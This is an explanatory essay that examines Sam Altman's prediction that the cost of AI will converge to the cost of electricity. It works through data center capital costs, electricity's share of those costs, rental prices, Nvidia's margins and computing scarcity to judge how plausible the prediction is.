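# Sam Altman's claim that the cost of intelligence will converge to the cost of electricity

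## What Altman claimed and what "the cost of intelligence" can mean

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. In June 2025 he published a short essay about where artificial intelligence (AI) is heading. In it, he predicted that once machines build the data centers, the cost of AI should fall almost to the cost of the electricity that runs it.

AI companies first train a model by running a huge computation over a mass of data. Then they run the finished model to produce answers, which engineers call inference. Both stages need specialized chips, buildings to house them and a lot of power. The industry measures data centers by the power they can draw, so a "gigawatt of data center" can draw a billion watts. Altman predicts that electricity will eventually account for nearly all of the cost of AI. A country that wants more AI would then mostly need more power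 plants. If he is wrong, a large part of what people pay for AI will keep going to the owners of the chips, buildings and models.

### The sentence and the argument before it

Altman's argument in *The Gentle Singularity* starts with people making the first million humanoid robots "the old-fashioned way." Those robots then take over the supply chain, digging and refining minerals, driving trucks and running factories. They build more robots, which build chip factories and data centers. As this automation proceeds, he predicts, "the cost of intelligence should eventually converge to near the cost of electricity."

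Altman does not explain why robots that build things quickly should also make them cheap. The natural explanation comes from tracing what each company pays for. A data center's owner pays a chip maker, who pays for machines and wages; the machine maker pays for parts and wages, and so on back to the mine. If robots do the work at every stage, there are no wages to pay, and the robots are cheap too because other robots made them. The remaining cost is whatever automation cannot make cheaper, which Altman takes to be electricity. Ore, land and the return that investors expect would also remain. Altman gives no figure for any of them, though his word "near" allows for some cost beyond electricity.

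The sentence is heavily hedged. "Should" makes it an expectation, "eventually" removes any deadline, and "near" allows a gap of unstated size. Altman dates some other predictions in the essay (robots that do real-world tasks may arrive in 2027, for instance), but he gives no date or calculation for this one. He adds that an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 watt-hours, but that figure measures only energy use, not the other costs.

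He had made the same claim a month earlier with fewer hedges. On 8 May 2025 Altman testified before the US Senate Commerce Committee, where Senator Ted Budd asked how federal policy could help AI develop in the United States. According to *Transcript* (Lima-Strong, 2025), Altman answered that robots would eventually make the chips and network gear ever more cheaply, "but an electron is an electron." In time, he said, "the cost of AI will converge to the cost of energy," and the abundance of energy will limit the abundance of AI. He said "will" where he later used "should," and he did not say "near." His claim about abundance concerns quantity, and it makes energy the final bottleneck, the input that limits total output however cheap the others become.

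The price of electricity, which Altman's argument treats as the lower limit on the cost of intelligence, may also fall. The remark about electrons suggests that engineers can keep improving a chip but cannot improve a unit of power. That is true, but it is much less obvious that they cannot make the unit cheaper. Robots that can build a chip factory can presumably build a solar farm, and Altman himself expects energy to become abundant.

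Altman seems to have first made the claim in a spoken answer at a hearing. His written statement for that hearing, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), includes figures on how fast AI is getting cheaper but does not mention electricity as the cost that remains.

Altman also has a personal interest in energy through his investment in Helion, a company trying to generate power by nuclear fusion. He mentioned working on it in his opening remarks to the senators. A forecast that the cost of AI will converge to the cost of energy benefits such a company. That doesn't make the forecast wrong, but it is relevant to his recommendation of energy as a long-term national investment.

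### Older versions of the idea

Most of the reasoning was already in Altman's 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. The title refers to the observation that chips became twice as powerful for the same price about every two years. Altman argued that AI would extend this to other goods, because labor is the main cost at many levels of the supply chain and AI would push the price of many kinds of labor toward zero. In his example, robots build a house on land you already own, using materials from the site and solar power. The house then costs about as much as renting the robots, which is cheap if other robots made them.

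The mechanism is the same as in 2025, but in the house example energy is free and the cost of renting the robots remains, whereas in the 2025 version the machines are nearly free and the cost of energy remains. The house example also assumes you already own the land, which excludes one of the most expensive parts of a house.

Near the end of *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman borrows an older phrase when he writes that intelligence "too cheap to meter" is well within grasp. Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, used it about electricity in a 1954 speech to science writers. Some defenders of the nuclear industry later argued that Strauss had meant fusion, which was then a secret program. In *Too Cheap to Meter*, published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the agency's historian Thomas Wellock reviewed the evidence and concluded that Strauss meant fission, the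 process used in ordinary nuclear plants, and was speaking only for himself.

The power companies disliked the phrase from the start. The president of Cleveland Electric Illuminating called it a myth, because fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill. Even if fuel were nearly free, the customer would still have to pay for the rest of the system. Altman instead expects the equipment to become nearly free, leaving the cost of the fuel, which for AI is electricity. This answers the Cleveland objection only if the equipment does become cheap.

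### How he has restated it

Altman has repeatedly returned to both the slogan and the mechanism. In July 2025 he told an audience at the Federal Reserve that the industry looked "about to deliver" intelligence too cheap to meter, as Lichtenberg (2025) reported in *'Intelligence too cheap to meter' is AI's next frontier, Sam Altman says*. That October, in *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (Conversations with Tyler, 2025), the economist Tyler Cowen asked him why the world doesn't simply make more AI chips. Altman answered that it needs to make more electrons, which he expected fusion and solar to supply in the long run. He also said that people will always want more computing if it gets cheaper, as they do with energy. Economists call this increase in total use a rebound effect, or the Jevons paradox.

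By July 2026 the order had changed. When asked what physically stands in the way of abundant intelligence, Altman named transistors first and energy second, according to 茄子's *奥尔特曼最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese summary of the interview. This is consistent with a claim about "eventually," but the transistors he expects to become cheap are currently what he finds hardest to get. The robots are also still to come. Cheeky Pint's *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (2026), a podcast interview from October, covers how robotics will help scale up gigawatt data centers. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI创始人奥特曼谈Codex宕机、Token计费争议与多智能体算力竞赛* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of that interview, describes robots on OpenAI's building sites as a plan.

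The best-known restatement dates from 11 March 2026, when Altman spoke at an infrastructure summit held by the investment firm BlackRock (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance*). Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility* pointed out that his interviewer sits on OpenAI's board. In Rev's transcript, *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*, Altman says he wants intelligence to be too cheap to meter, an old phrase from the energy industry that, he admits, "didn't quite work." About a minute later, he describes intelligence as a utility like electricity or water, which people will buy from OpenAI "on a meter."

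Strauss had used water as his example of something too cheap to meter. "Too cheap to meter" and Altman's convergence claim fit different products. A seller can stop metering when one more unit costs almost nothing, as with a song on a streaming service. If AI's cost is nearly all electricity, every answer adds to the seller's bill, so the seller has a reason to meter. Both slogans can hold only if the electricity used for each answer costs almost nothing, and that does not follow from the convergence claim.

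### Four things "cost" can mean

Short-run marginal cost is the extra cost of producing one more unit when the equipment already exists. Suppose a taxi company already owns its car and pays the driver a fixed wage for the evening. If a ride across town uses $2 of fuel, one more ride costs the company little more than $2.

But a company that wants to sell more rides year after year has to buy more cars, replace the old ones and hire more drivers. If that adds 12 dollars a ride, the long-run marginal cost is 14 dollars. Part of this is capital cost, the yearly cost of owning the cars, which consists of their wear and obsolescence plus the return owed to whoever financed them. The company also paid programmers to write a booking app, which is a fixed cost because it does not grow with use. Spread over all the rides, the app adds 2 dollars, bringing the average cost to 16 dollars a ride.

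The passenger ordinarily pays 20 dollars, but pays 45 on New Year's Eve because nobody can produce more taxis by midnight. The extra 25 dollars is a scarcity rent, the part of a price above production cost that a seller earns because supply cannot grow fast enough. Fuel is all of the first cost, a seventh of the second, an eighth of the third and a tenth of the ordinary fare. The meaning of Altman's claim likewise depends on which cost or price "the cost of intelligence" refers to.

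| Reading | What it counts for AI | What the claim would then mean |
|---|---|---|
| Short-run marginal cost | Mostly electricity, because the chips and buildings exist | Roughly true already |
| Long-run marginal cost | Electricity, plus building and replacing chips, buildings and power equipment | Automation makes the hardware so cheap that electricity dominates |
| Average cost | All of the above, plus research and training | Research and training also shrink to little per answer |
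| Price to users | All of the above, plus profit and any scarcity rent | Sellers pass the savings on and shortages end |

### "Intelligence" has no agreed unit

AI companies mostly count tokens, pieces of text about three quarters of an English word long, but a token from a weak model and a token from a strong one are hardly the same product. Altman has used several measures. In his Senate statement he wrote that the cost of a given level of AI capability falls about tenfold every 12 months, a figure that also appears in his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*. His evidence was the price per token, which dropped about 150-fold between early 2023 and mid-2024. A tenfold yearly fall would come to perhaps 20- or 30-fold over that period, so the two measures give very different results. At the BlackRock summit he used a third measure, the cost of getting the same answer to a hard problem,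 which he said had fallen about a thousandfold in roughly 16 months, though he was unsure of the dates.

These measures can move in opposite directions. If the price of a token halves but a new model writes ten times as many tokens while reasoning, the task costs five times as much. There is also no obvious limit to what the most ambitious tasks can cost. 虎嗅网 reports that OpenAI spent about $10 million on computing for a single proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

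"The cost of intelligence" can also mean the cost per hour of human-equivalent work. At the Federal Reserve, Altman described a coding job that used to take an expert days and that AI finished in five minutes for less than a dollar. If "days" means two working days, that is about six cents per hour of human work. A better model could halve that figure even if the price per token stayed the same. The choice of unit has also been a commercial problem for OpenAI, which planned to charge by the task instead of by the token. Customers objected because they preferred a token count to a price they couldn't check.

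The missing unit does less damage to the electricity claim than one might expect. Write the cost of one unit of output, whatever the unit, as

C = e × p + K

where e is the electricity it uses, p is the price of electricity and K is everything else. The claim is that K becomes small beside e × p. That is a statement about shares, and electricity's share of a given workload is the same whether one counts tokens, tasks or hours. The unit matters when someone asks how cheap AI will be, which is a separate question.

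The formula also shows why the statistics Altman favors are weak evidence for convergence. When better software gets the same answer with a tenth of the computing, it needs about a tenth of the electricity and a tenth of the chip time. AI could become a thousand times cheaper this way while electricity's share of the total cost barely changed. For the total cost to converge to the cost of electricity, K has to fall faster than the electricity cost does.

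### The reading that fits his words

Long-run marginal cost fits Altman's claim best. He ties the convergence to the automation of data center production, a condition he wouldn't need if he meant the short run, when the data centers are already built and electricity is most of the marginal cost. In the Senate he said that chips and network gear would get cheaper, and long-run marginal cost includes that equipment while short-run marginal cost does not.

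Average cost is a worse fit, because neither the essay nor the Senate answer says research or training will become cheap. In a 2026 podcast interview, which 龙 summarized in *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, Altman instead said that a modest profit on trillions of dollars of revenue would cover the training of large models. That also counts against reading his sentence as a price forecast, despite the talk of meters. If profit on inference pays for training, OpenAI has to charge users more than inference costs, even after robots have built the data centers.

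## How much of AI's cost is electricity, and whether automation could remove the rest

The long-run cost of a unit of AI output, with its non-electric part written out, is

unit cost = (capital cost + staff and upkeep + electricity price × energy used) / output

where everything in the brackets is a yearly amount. Research and training do not appear because they are fixed costs.

### One gigawatt for one year

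A data center that draws one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity costs about $0.88 billion. Building the data center and filling it with chips costs about $50 billion. Chips become outdated within a few years, so spreading that cost over five years gives $10 billion a year, before interest. Electricity is then about 8% of the total annual cost, excluding staff and upkeep.

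Analysts disagree about the $50 billion. Bank of America estimates $49 billion per gigawatt, or $57 billion for data centers devoted to AI, according to Reuters' *Data center spending to more than double to $2.1 trillion by 2028* (2026). The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh estimates $41 billion in *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026). The research firm Bernstein estimates between $34.6 billion and $39.5 billion, depending on the chips, according to 金融界's *伯恩斯坦：1GW数据中心资本开支约346亿至395亿美元* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. Across these estimates, electricity's share ranges only from about 7% to 11%. Bernstein concludes that the main burden is capital spending and depreciation, not power.

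A more careful model gives nearly the same answer. The research group Epoch AI estimates that a typical AI data center owned by a big American cloud company costs $8.5 million a year per megawatt of computing equipment, or $8.5 billion per gigawatt. That includes maintenance, labor, taxes, land, water and a return for investors. Epoch AI assumes that power costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, that the equipment runs at 71% of capacity on average, and that cooling and other overhead add 14% to its electricity use. On those assumptions, a gigawatt of equipment would need 7.1 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, costing $0.59 billion, or about 7% of the total. The cheaper power and lower use roughly offset the lower capital cost.

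### One query and a million tokens

Altman says an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 watt-hours, which costs about 0.0034 cents at the same price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A dollar of electricity therefore buys about 29,000 queries. If electricity is 8% of the cost, a dollar buys about 2,400 queries once chips and buildings are included.

*What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), a guide from Epoch AI, gives a newer and higher estimate of about 0.6 watt-hours for a 100-word message to a free chatbot, or 0.006 cents of electricity. But this includes a share of the energy spent developing the model, so it doesn't show that answers now use more energy. Agents use substantially more energy than chatbots because they read more, reason longer and write more.

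Altman does not say how long an answer is, so converting his figure from queries to tokens requires a guess. At 400 tokens, or about 300 words, his figure implies 0.85 kilowatt-hours per million tokens. That much electricity costs eight or nine cents, out of a total cost of about a dollar. If answers were half as long, both numbers would double.

In the short run, a company with spare capacity pays little more than the price of the electricity to answer one more query. That query adds somewhat less electricity use than the average per query, because servers draw power even when idle. But a company that has to build a data center to answer the same query pays about 12 times the price of the electricity.

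### How far the capital cost would have to fall

Even if "near the cost of electricity" means only that electricity is half of the total, capital cost must fall from $10 billion a year to $0.88 billion on the same assumptions (five years, no interest, 10-cent power). Building a gigawatt of capacity would then have to cost $4.4 billion, an 11-fold reduction. For electricity to reach 90% of the total, which is closer to the ordinary meaning of "near", the construction cost must fall about 100-fold, to less than $0.5 billion.

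Longer-lasting hardware would lower the yearly cost of owning it, because the owner could spread the purchase price over more years. Interest raises that yearly cost. The table below keeps the build cost at $50 billion and compares no interest with an 8% yearly return to investors, a rate chosen for illustration.

| Life of chips and buildings | Electricity's share, no interest | Electricity's share, 8% return |
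|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 5% | 4% |
| 5 years | 8% | 7% |
| 10 years | 15% | 11% |
| 20 years | 26% | 15% |
| Never wear out | 100% | 18% |

The last row matters most for a claim about "eventually." Even if chip progress slowed until chips stayed useful for decades, and nothing ever broke, investors who put up $50 billion at 8% would still want $4 billion a year for as long as their money was tied up. Durability alone therefore can't raise electricity's share of the total cost above 18%. The build cost also has to fall. With an 8% return on five-year equipment, it has to fall about 14-fold for electricity to be half the total and 130-fold for it to be 90%.

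Epoch AI's model is similarly sensitive to how long the computing equipment lasts. A three-year life raises the yearly cost of its one-gigawatt data center to about $13 billion and lowers electricity's share to about 4.5%. A seven-year life lowers the cost to about $7 billion and raises electricity's share to about 8.4%.

Free chips would not bring the cost of AI down to the cost of electricity either. Van Nieuwerburgh divides the $8.2 billion cost of a 200-megawatt campus into $5.6 billion for computing equipment, $2.2 billion for the facility and $0.4 billion for power infrastructure. At a gigawatt, the facility and power infrastructure would cost $13 billion. Epoch AI assigns 13% of a facility's price to each year of use. At that rate, an owner with free chips would still pay $1.7 billion a year for the building and its electrical equipment, almost twice the electricity bill. So if robots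 made the chips free but lowered no other costs, electricity would be only about a third of the remaining cost.

### Altman's $20 billion target

In a livestream on 28 October 2025, Altman said OpenAI had committed to about 30 gigawatts of computing at a cost of about $1.4 trillion, or about $47 billion per gigawatt. He eventually wanted to add a gigawatt every week and lower the cost per gigawatt to "like $20 billion over that five-year lifecycle of that equipment," according to Briefly's *5 interesting quotes from Sam Altman's livestream*.

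It is unclear what the $20 billion includes. "Over that five-year lifecycle" could mean everything the owner pays in five years, including electricity, but other reports of the livestream suggest the figure covers only construction. Slashdot's *OpenAI Wants To Get To $1 Trillion a Year in Infrastructure Spend* (2025) says Altman hopes to build each gigawatt for about $20 billion. Storyboard18's *Sam Altman unveils $1.4 trillion AI expansion plan*, citing Reuters, says he expected capital costs might halve but didn't explain how.

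The ambiguity hardly changes the result. If $20 billion is the build cost, capital comes to $4 billion a year and electricity is 18% of the total. If the $20 billion covers everything, five years of electricity account for $4.4 billion of it, or 22%. Achieving Altman's aspiration would raise electricity's share from about a twelfth to about a fifth. That would save OpenAI a lot of money, but a 2.5-fold cut is far short of 11-fold.

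The cost of a gigawatt of data center capacity showed little sign of falling between October 2025 and October 2026. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), an Investing.com article, reports that Bernstein estimated about $35 billion in October 2025. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, gave a figure of $50–60 billion, and Bernstein thought it was looking ahead to later generations of chips. Bernstein's October 2026 range again starts at about $35 billion. Nvidia's new Vera Rubin system is at the expensive end, and Jalapeno, OpenAI's own chip, is cheaper.

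Bank of America's estimates seem to have risen. AllMind's undated, automated summary of an earlier note from the bank gives $39 million per megawatt for a traditional data center and $52 million for an AI one. The bank's newer note gives $49 million and $57 million. This is weak evidence of a trend because the categories may not match exactly. Epoch AI's estimate fell from $10.8 million to $8.5 million a year per megawatt, but the newer estimate is for a larger site with different servers and newer prices. Most of these figures are also less precise than they look. For example, Bernstein cut its estimate for a single Rubin rack by 17%, from $9.1 million to $7.52 million, mainly because it changed its assumptions about memory and storage.

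AI can get much cheaper even if the cost per gigawatt stays flat, because newer chips do more computing with the same power. But like better software, these chips leave electricity's share of the cost about the same.

### What robots could remove

The automation Altman describes could cut costs by more than the wages it eliminates. In rich economies, wages and other pay make up somewhat more than half of all income, so if robots replaced every worker while profits and rents stayed the same, costs would fall by a factor of a little over two. The larger reductions come from robots building cheaper robots, because investors' return is a percentage of what the machines cost and falls along with it. An 11-fold or even a 100-fold fall is therefore possible in principle, but only if almost every supplier automates and competition removes most of the profit.

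Chip factories are a hard place to start cutting costs with automation. Advanced ones already use automated carriers to move silicon wafers between machines, and relatively few people work on the factory floor. Much of the expense is in the machines, especially the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon with light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced kind. For automation to make these machines cheaper, robots would have to take over some of the most exacting engineering in the world.

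Factories also receive a small share of the money. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* reports a breakdown by Bernstein in which contract chip makers, memory makers and the companies that build chip-making machines each receive about 3–4% of a data center's build cost, or $1 billion to $1.2 billion per gigawatt. If robots did all of that work for free and the savings reached the buyer, a gigawatt would cost about a tenth less. Much of the remaining hardware cost is chip designers' profit, which adding robots would not reduce by itself. Raw materials make up very little of a chip's price, so automating mining would save more on the building's copper and steel than on its chips.

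In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman suggests that AI researchers may discover "new computing substrates," meaning something other than today's silicon chips. That could remove the need for the lithography machines. This argument differs from the one about robots because the saving would come from an invention, and nobody can say what that invention would cost to manufacture.

Buildings and electrical equipment look more suitable for robots. Bernstein puts mechanical and electrical systems at nearly a third of the build cost, including about 6% for generators and turbines and 5% for transformers. These are heavy, fairly standard products whose prices already vary a good deal. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* estimates that a 400-megawatt data center, excluding computing hardware, costs about $2.4 billion to construct in China and $4 billion in the United States.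 That is a 40% saving without humanoid robots, though it applies to the smaller part of the total cost.

Construction is getting more expensive for now. The property firm JLL expected the average worldwide cost, again excluding computing hardware, to rise 6% in 2026 to $11.3 million per megawatt, according to Quartz (2026). Even if robots did the building, projects would still have to wait for permits. Quartz also reports that the capacity under construction in the main North American markets fell from 6,350 to 5,994 megawatts during 2025, as permits, zoning approvals and power connections took longer.

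Human crews can already build quickly when the paperwork and power are in place. Ostrovsky notes that Elon Musk's company xAI brought a 140-megawatt data center online in 122 days by installing gas turbines. Building faster saves money because investors want a return on their money during construction. If $50 billion is spent evenly over two years, each dollar is tied up for an average of one year before the site is finished, which costs $4 billion at 8%. Finishing in six months would save $3 billion of that, or 6% of the build cost.

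Very little of this automation exists yet. OpenAI's robots for its own building sites were still a plan in October 2026. Bank of America Institute's *Can the AI buildout keep building?* (2026) lists labor, along with power and supply chains, among the physical constraints that may increasingly set the pace of construction. Altman's argument begins after people have built the first million humanoid robots, so the lack of robots today doesn't refute it. But how much robots would reduce the cost of a data center is still untested.

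### If robots can build power plants too

If automation makes a data center ten times cheaper, it might do the same for a solar farm and its transmission line. In the one-gigawatt example, capital would then cost $1 billion a year and electricity $0.088 billion. AI would be ten times cheaper, but electricity would still be 8% of its cost. If the price of power halved and nothing else changed, electricity's share would fall to about 4%, and the build cost would then have to fall 23-fold, instead of 11-fold, for electricity to make up half.

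Altman can answer that the costs of chips and electricity will not fall together. Ostrovsky reports that American electricity prices, adjusted for inflation, have stayed roughly flat since the early 2000s, while computing has become far cheaper. Some power plants burn fuel, and all need land and a connection to customers, for which permits and rights of way matter a lot. Most of a chip's cost, by contrast, is know-how, precision manufacturing and profit rather than materials, so it has further to fall.

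This seems right, but it makes the claim depend on capital costs falling much faster than the price of electricity. Suppose automation eventually cuts capital costs 100-fold and the price of electricity only 5-fold. Capital would cost $0.1 billion a year and electricity about $0.18 billion, so electricity would be 64% of the total. AI would cost about a fortieth of what it does now, but the convergence would still be only partial. Cheaper electricity benefits AI buyers but makes Altman's claim harder to satisfy.

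### Better chips and the falling cost of power per token

Electricity also doesn't set a fixed minimum cost, because the amount needed per token keeps falling. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40% a year. Power use outside the main processors could also fall. Epoch AI estimates that an AI data center at full load draws 2.44 watts for every watt its graphics processors use, with the other 1.44 watts going to other parts of the servers, networking, cooling and losses. Software improvements further reduce the electricity needed per token.

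AI could eventually cost less than its electricity costs today without refuting Altman. He claimed that the two costs will converge, and the gap between them can close while both are falling.

Gains in energy efficiency make it harder for electricity to become most of the cost. When hardware does 40% more computing per unit of energy each year, the electricity for a given computation falls by about 29% a year. At a constant price of power, the capital cost of that computation also has to fall about 29% a year just to keep electricity's share at 8%, as it does when the cost per gigawatt stays flat. For electricity to reach half of the total in ten years, capital cost per computation would have to fall about 44% a year. To reach 90% in that time, it would have to fall about 55% a year.

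## Whether prices would follow costs: chip margins, scarce computing power and concentration

Even if robots made data centers very cheap, people would pay less for AI only if its sellers passed the savings on. Competition normally makes them do so. If a one-gigawatt data center costs $10 billion a year to own and run, and AI companies will rent it for $20 billion, other investors will build their own and charge less. They will stop building when the rent just covers the cost, including an ordinary return on their money. The price then equals long-run marginal cost.

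For that to happen, newcomers must be able to get chips and power, their suppliers must face competition too, and sellers must not have large fixed costs to recover. The AI industry in late 2026 meets none of these conditions. Any saving also has to pass through several markets, because a chip designer sells to a data center's owner, who rents computing power to an AI company, which sells tokens to users.

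### What a gigawatt rents for

On 21 October 2026 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told a conference in Berlin that a gigawatt of AI infrastructure costs about $50 billion, and he used "$40 billion per year of revenue generation" in his arithmetic. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares that remark with what data center companies have disclosed. Revenue of $40 billion would be about 45 times the annual electricity bill. But according to *黄仁勋，算了一笔100亿美元的账* (China Securities Journal, 2026), Huang assumed the $40 billion to show that opening three months late would lose $10 billion in revenue. He was presenting a modular system that he said would speed up installation, so a high revenue figure helped his case.

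Some customers pay that much, though only for short periods. CoreWeave, IREN and Nscale fill data centers with AI chips and rent them out. The table compares their prices with $0.88 million, the cost of a megawatt of electricity for a year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

| Contract | Length | Yearly price per megawatt | Multiple of the electricity bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, recent short contracts | 3–6 months | about $40 million | 45 |
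| IREN, recent contracts | 3 years | over $20 million | over 23 |
| IREN with Nvidia | 5 years | $18.2–18.7 million | 21 |
| Nscale, average | 5 years or more | $13.45 million | 15 |
| IREN with Microsoft | 5 years | $9.7 million | 11 |

CoreWeave and IREN published the prices in the first two rows. Cape Fear Advisors calculated the others by dividing each contract's value by its capacity. Most of the prices are per megawatt of computing equipment, and IREN's sites need about 1.6 megawatts in total for each megawatt of equipment. At that ratio, the electricity could cost up to $1.4 million, and Microsoft would be paying about 7 times the electricity bill instead of 11.

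The price Microsoft pays IREN is close to long-run marginal cost. Over five years, Microsoft pays $48.3 million per megawatt for a site and chips that cost IREN $43–45 million. The difference has to cover power, staff and interest, and electricity alone would use up most or all of it, so IREN's profit depends largely on what the site and chips are worth after the fifth year. Competition can already push rental prices down to cost when a strong buyer commits for long enough, although that cost includes whatever Nvidia charged for the chips.

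A customer who wants computing for a few months pays about four times as much. Part of the difference compensates the owner for the risk of not finding another customer at that price. The contracts also differ in dates, chips and customers.

Risk is a poor explanation for rising rents on old chips, however. In CoreWeave's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), managers said that they had raised prices by about 25% in July, that near-term capacity was "effectively sold out," and that older chips rented for as much as they had years ago, or more. Insider Monkey's *CoreWeave Can Raise Prices Twice in Three Months* reports a further 10% increase since then. Nebius, a competitor, got 15% more for Nvidia's Blackwell chips at its first auction of computing capacity than it had ever charged, according to 龙, in *“AI云两强”CoreWeave和Nebius业绩强劲*. Its prices for older chips had risen more than 30% since the first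 quarter. Those chips were already paid for, so most of an increase like that is scarcity rent.

### How a shortage sets the price

Suppose 100 megawatts of data center capacity are for rent and three companies want 50 each. One company could earn $50 million a year per megawatt, another $30 million and the last $12 million. The two highest bidders get the capacity at a price between $12 million, enough to outbid the third company, and $30 million. That price is the same whether the capacity costs its owner $10 million or $1 million. Adding another 50 megawatts would bring the price down to $12 million or less. Altman's robots would therefore have to build many more data centers to lower prices during a shortage, because building the same number more cheaply would only raise the owners' profit.

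Altman expects the shortage of computing power to last. *奥特曼：廉价Token重塑创业规则* (李) reports that at Stanford in June 2026 he described a huge shortage and said demand might grow faster than new hardware. He expected each person eventually to run ten or even a hundred AI assistants at once. *OpenAI’s new pricing tiers highlight compute bottleneck* (Albergotti, 2026) links OpenAI's pricing to this shortage.

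This is consistent with a claim about cost, because production can get cheaper while prices stay high, but not with a forecast that users will pay little more than the cost of electricity. If demand keeps exceeding supply, the owners of whatever is scarce keep the difference between the price and the cost of production.

Electricity could be the scarce resource, as Altman suggested in the Senate. If chips became free and plentiful while power stayed short, and customers would still pay $20 million a year for a megawatt, power companies could charge up to $2.28 per kilowatt-hour, more than 20 times the price assumed so far. Electricity would then be almost the whole cost of AI, as Altman predicted, but AI would be no cheaper. Convergence would help users only if power became abundant along with chips.

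Suppliers are responding to the high prices. Huang expected Nvidia to sell twice as many chips in the following year, according to *Nvidia's Huang expects to sell twice as many chips next year* (Constantin, 2026). Nvidia's commitments to buy parts and manufacturing capacity rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter, according to *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (secwatch.observer, 2026). Nvidia's modular data centers are meant to cut installation from six months to as little as 14 days once the site has power, cooling and network connections. In other industries, similar bursts of building have often turned shortages into gluts. But if demand for computing more than doubles each year, doubling the supply of chips will not end the shortage.

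### Nvidia's share

Nvidia earned $65.3 billion in net income on $115.8 billion of revenue in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). That is 56 cents of profit per dollar of sales. The gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the products, was 74.8%. Research is a fixed cost paid out of this margin, but operating expenses, which include research, were only $9.2 billion. Operating income was $77.5 billion, or 67% of revenue.

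Suppose $30 billion of the $50 billion build cost goes to Nvidia, the most profitable company in the supply chain. If Nvidia charged only enough to cover its manufacturing and operating expenses, it would charge about $10 billion. The build cost would fall to $30 billion, and electricity would rise from 8% of the total yearly cost to about 13%. Buyers would save a great deal, but most of the gap between total cost and electricity cost would remain.

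Most of the companies that rent out Nvidia's chips are much less profitable. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) reports in *What Is the Point of the Neoclouds?* that CoreWeave lost $49 million on $2.6 billion of revenue in a quarter, before paying $640 million in interest. Amazon's cloud business earned 39 cents of operating profit per dollar of revenue and Google's earned 35.5 cents, though those figures cover all their cloud services. A company can collect record rents and still lose money if too much of that income goes to the chip designer and lenders.

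Nvidia's large margins give its customers a strong reason to design their own chips. Mytton's *AI data center energy in 2026* reports that Amazon told investors its Trainium2 chip offers about 30% better price-performance than comparable graphics processors, and that Trainium3 improves on that by another 30–40%. According to 虎嗅网, OpenAI is also designing chips, partly to get around supply bottlenecks. These in-house chips are probably the best reason to expect Nvidia's margin to shrink in the long run.

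Nvidia's gross margin hasn't shrunk much yet. Amazon's Trainium2 is largely sold out and Trainium3 nearly so, and a rival that can sell every chip it makes only has to charge a little less than Nvidia, not lower its prices to its own costs. Nvidia expects its margin to fall to 71–72% next quarter, but a change that small could easily come from higher component costs or a new product rather than from competition.

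### Two laboratories with most of the computing

AI companies also add a margin when they sell tokens. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated in the podcast interview *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028* (Patel, 2026) that each megawatt of computing costs a laboratory $10–15 million a year and that Anthropic's annual revenue per megawatt had reached as much as $50 million. At that level, electricity is under 2% of what users pay.

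Patel thinks these revenues will concentrate the industry. A laboratory that earns more from a megawatt can bid more for the next one. It can use the extra computing power to train a better model, which earns still more. He says Anthropic and OpenAI are getting about a third of the computing power that comes online in 2026, and he expects them to have most of the world's computing power within a few years. AI computing capacity is already concentrated by country, with about 75% in the United States and about 5% in Europe, according to McHugh (2026), in *Nvidia CEO encourages Europe's lagging AI sector*.

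A third is well short of a majority, and the forecast depends on the two companies continuing to earn far more per megawatt than anyone else. Two sellers can also be enough for a price war, but only if they have spare capacity. A laboratory whose computers are already fully used gains nothing by cutting its prices, because it can't serve more customers and earns less from the ones it has. So even fierce rivals may keep prices high until the shortage eases.

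*AI Doesn't Need More Energy* (Luccioni, 2025) argues that Altman's account of AI favors companies with huge supercomputers, which also fund many of the academics who study them. Sasha Luccioni, then the climate lead at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, published it eight days after Altman's Senate testimony. She rejects the premise that AI progress requires ever bigger models and more computing, though she grants that Altman's statement makes sense if it does. Engineers can train a small model to imitate a large one, or store a model's numbers less precisely, so that it runs on a laptop or phone.

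Her alternative comes closer to Altman's prediction than his data centers do. Someone who runs a free model on a laptop they already own pays only for electricity. They pay no margin to a laboratory or a cloud company, and none to a chip designer beyond what was included in the laptop's price. But a laptop can't run the models that customers pay most for. Anthropic could hardly earn $50 million per megawatt if small models were good enough for everything. Independent hosts of open models may also become harder to find, since Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face.

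### Paying for research and training

A company that sold tokens at the cost of electricity could not pay for its chips, research or training. The more tokens it sells, the less it has to add to the price of each one to cover research and training. On the Big Technology podcast, Altman guessed very roughly that an AI company might produce 10 trillion tokens a day. At that volume, a company that spent $10 billion a year on research and training (an illustrative figure) would have to charge $2.74 per million tokens to recover it, on top of about a dollar for electricity, chips and buildings.

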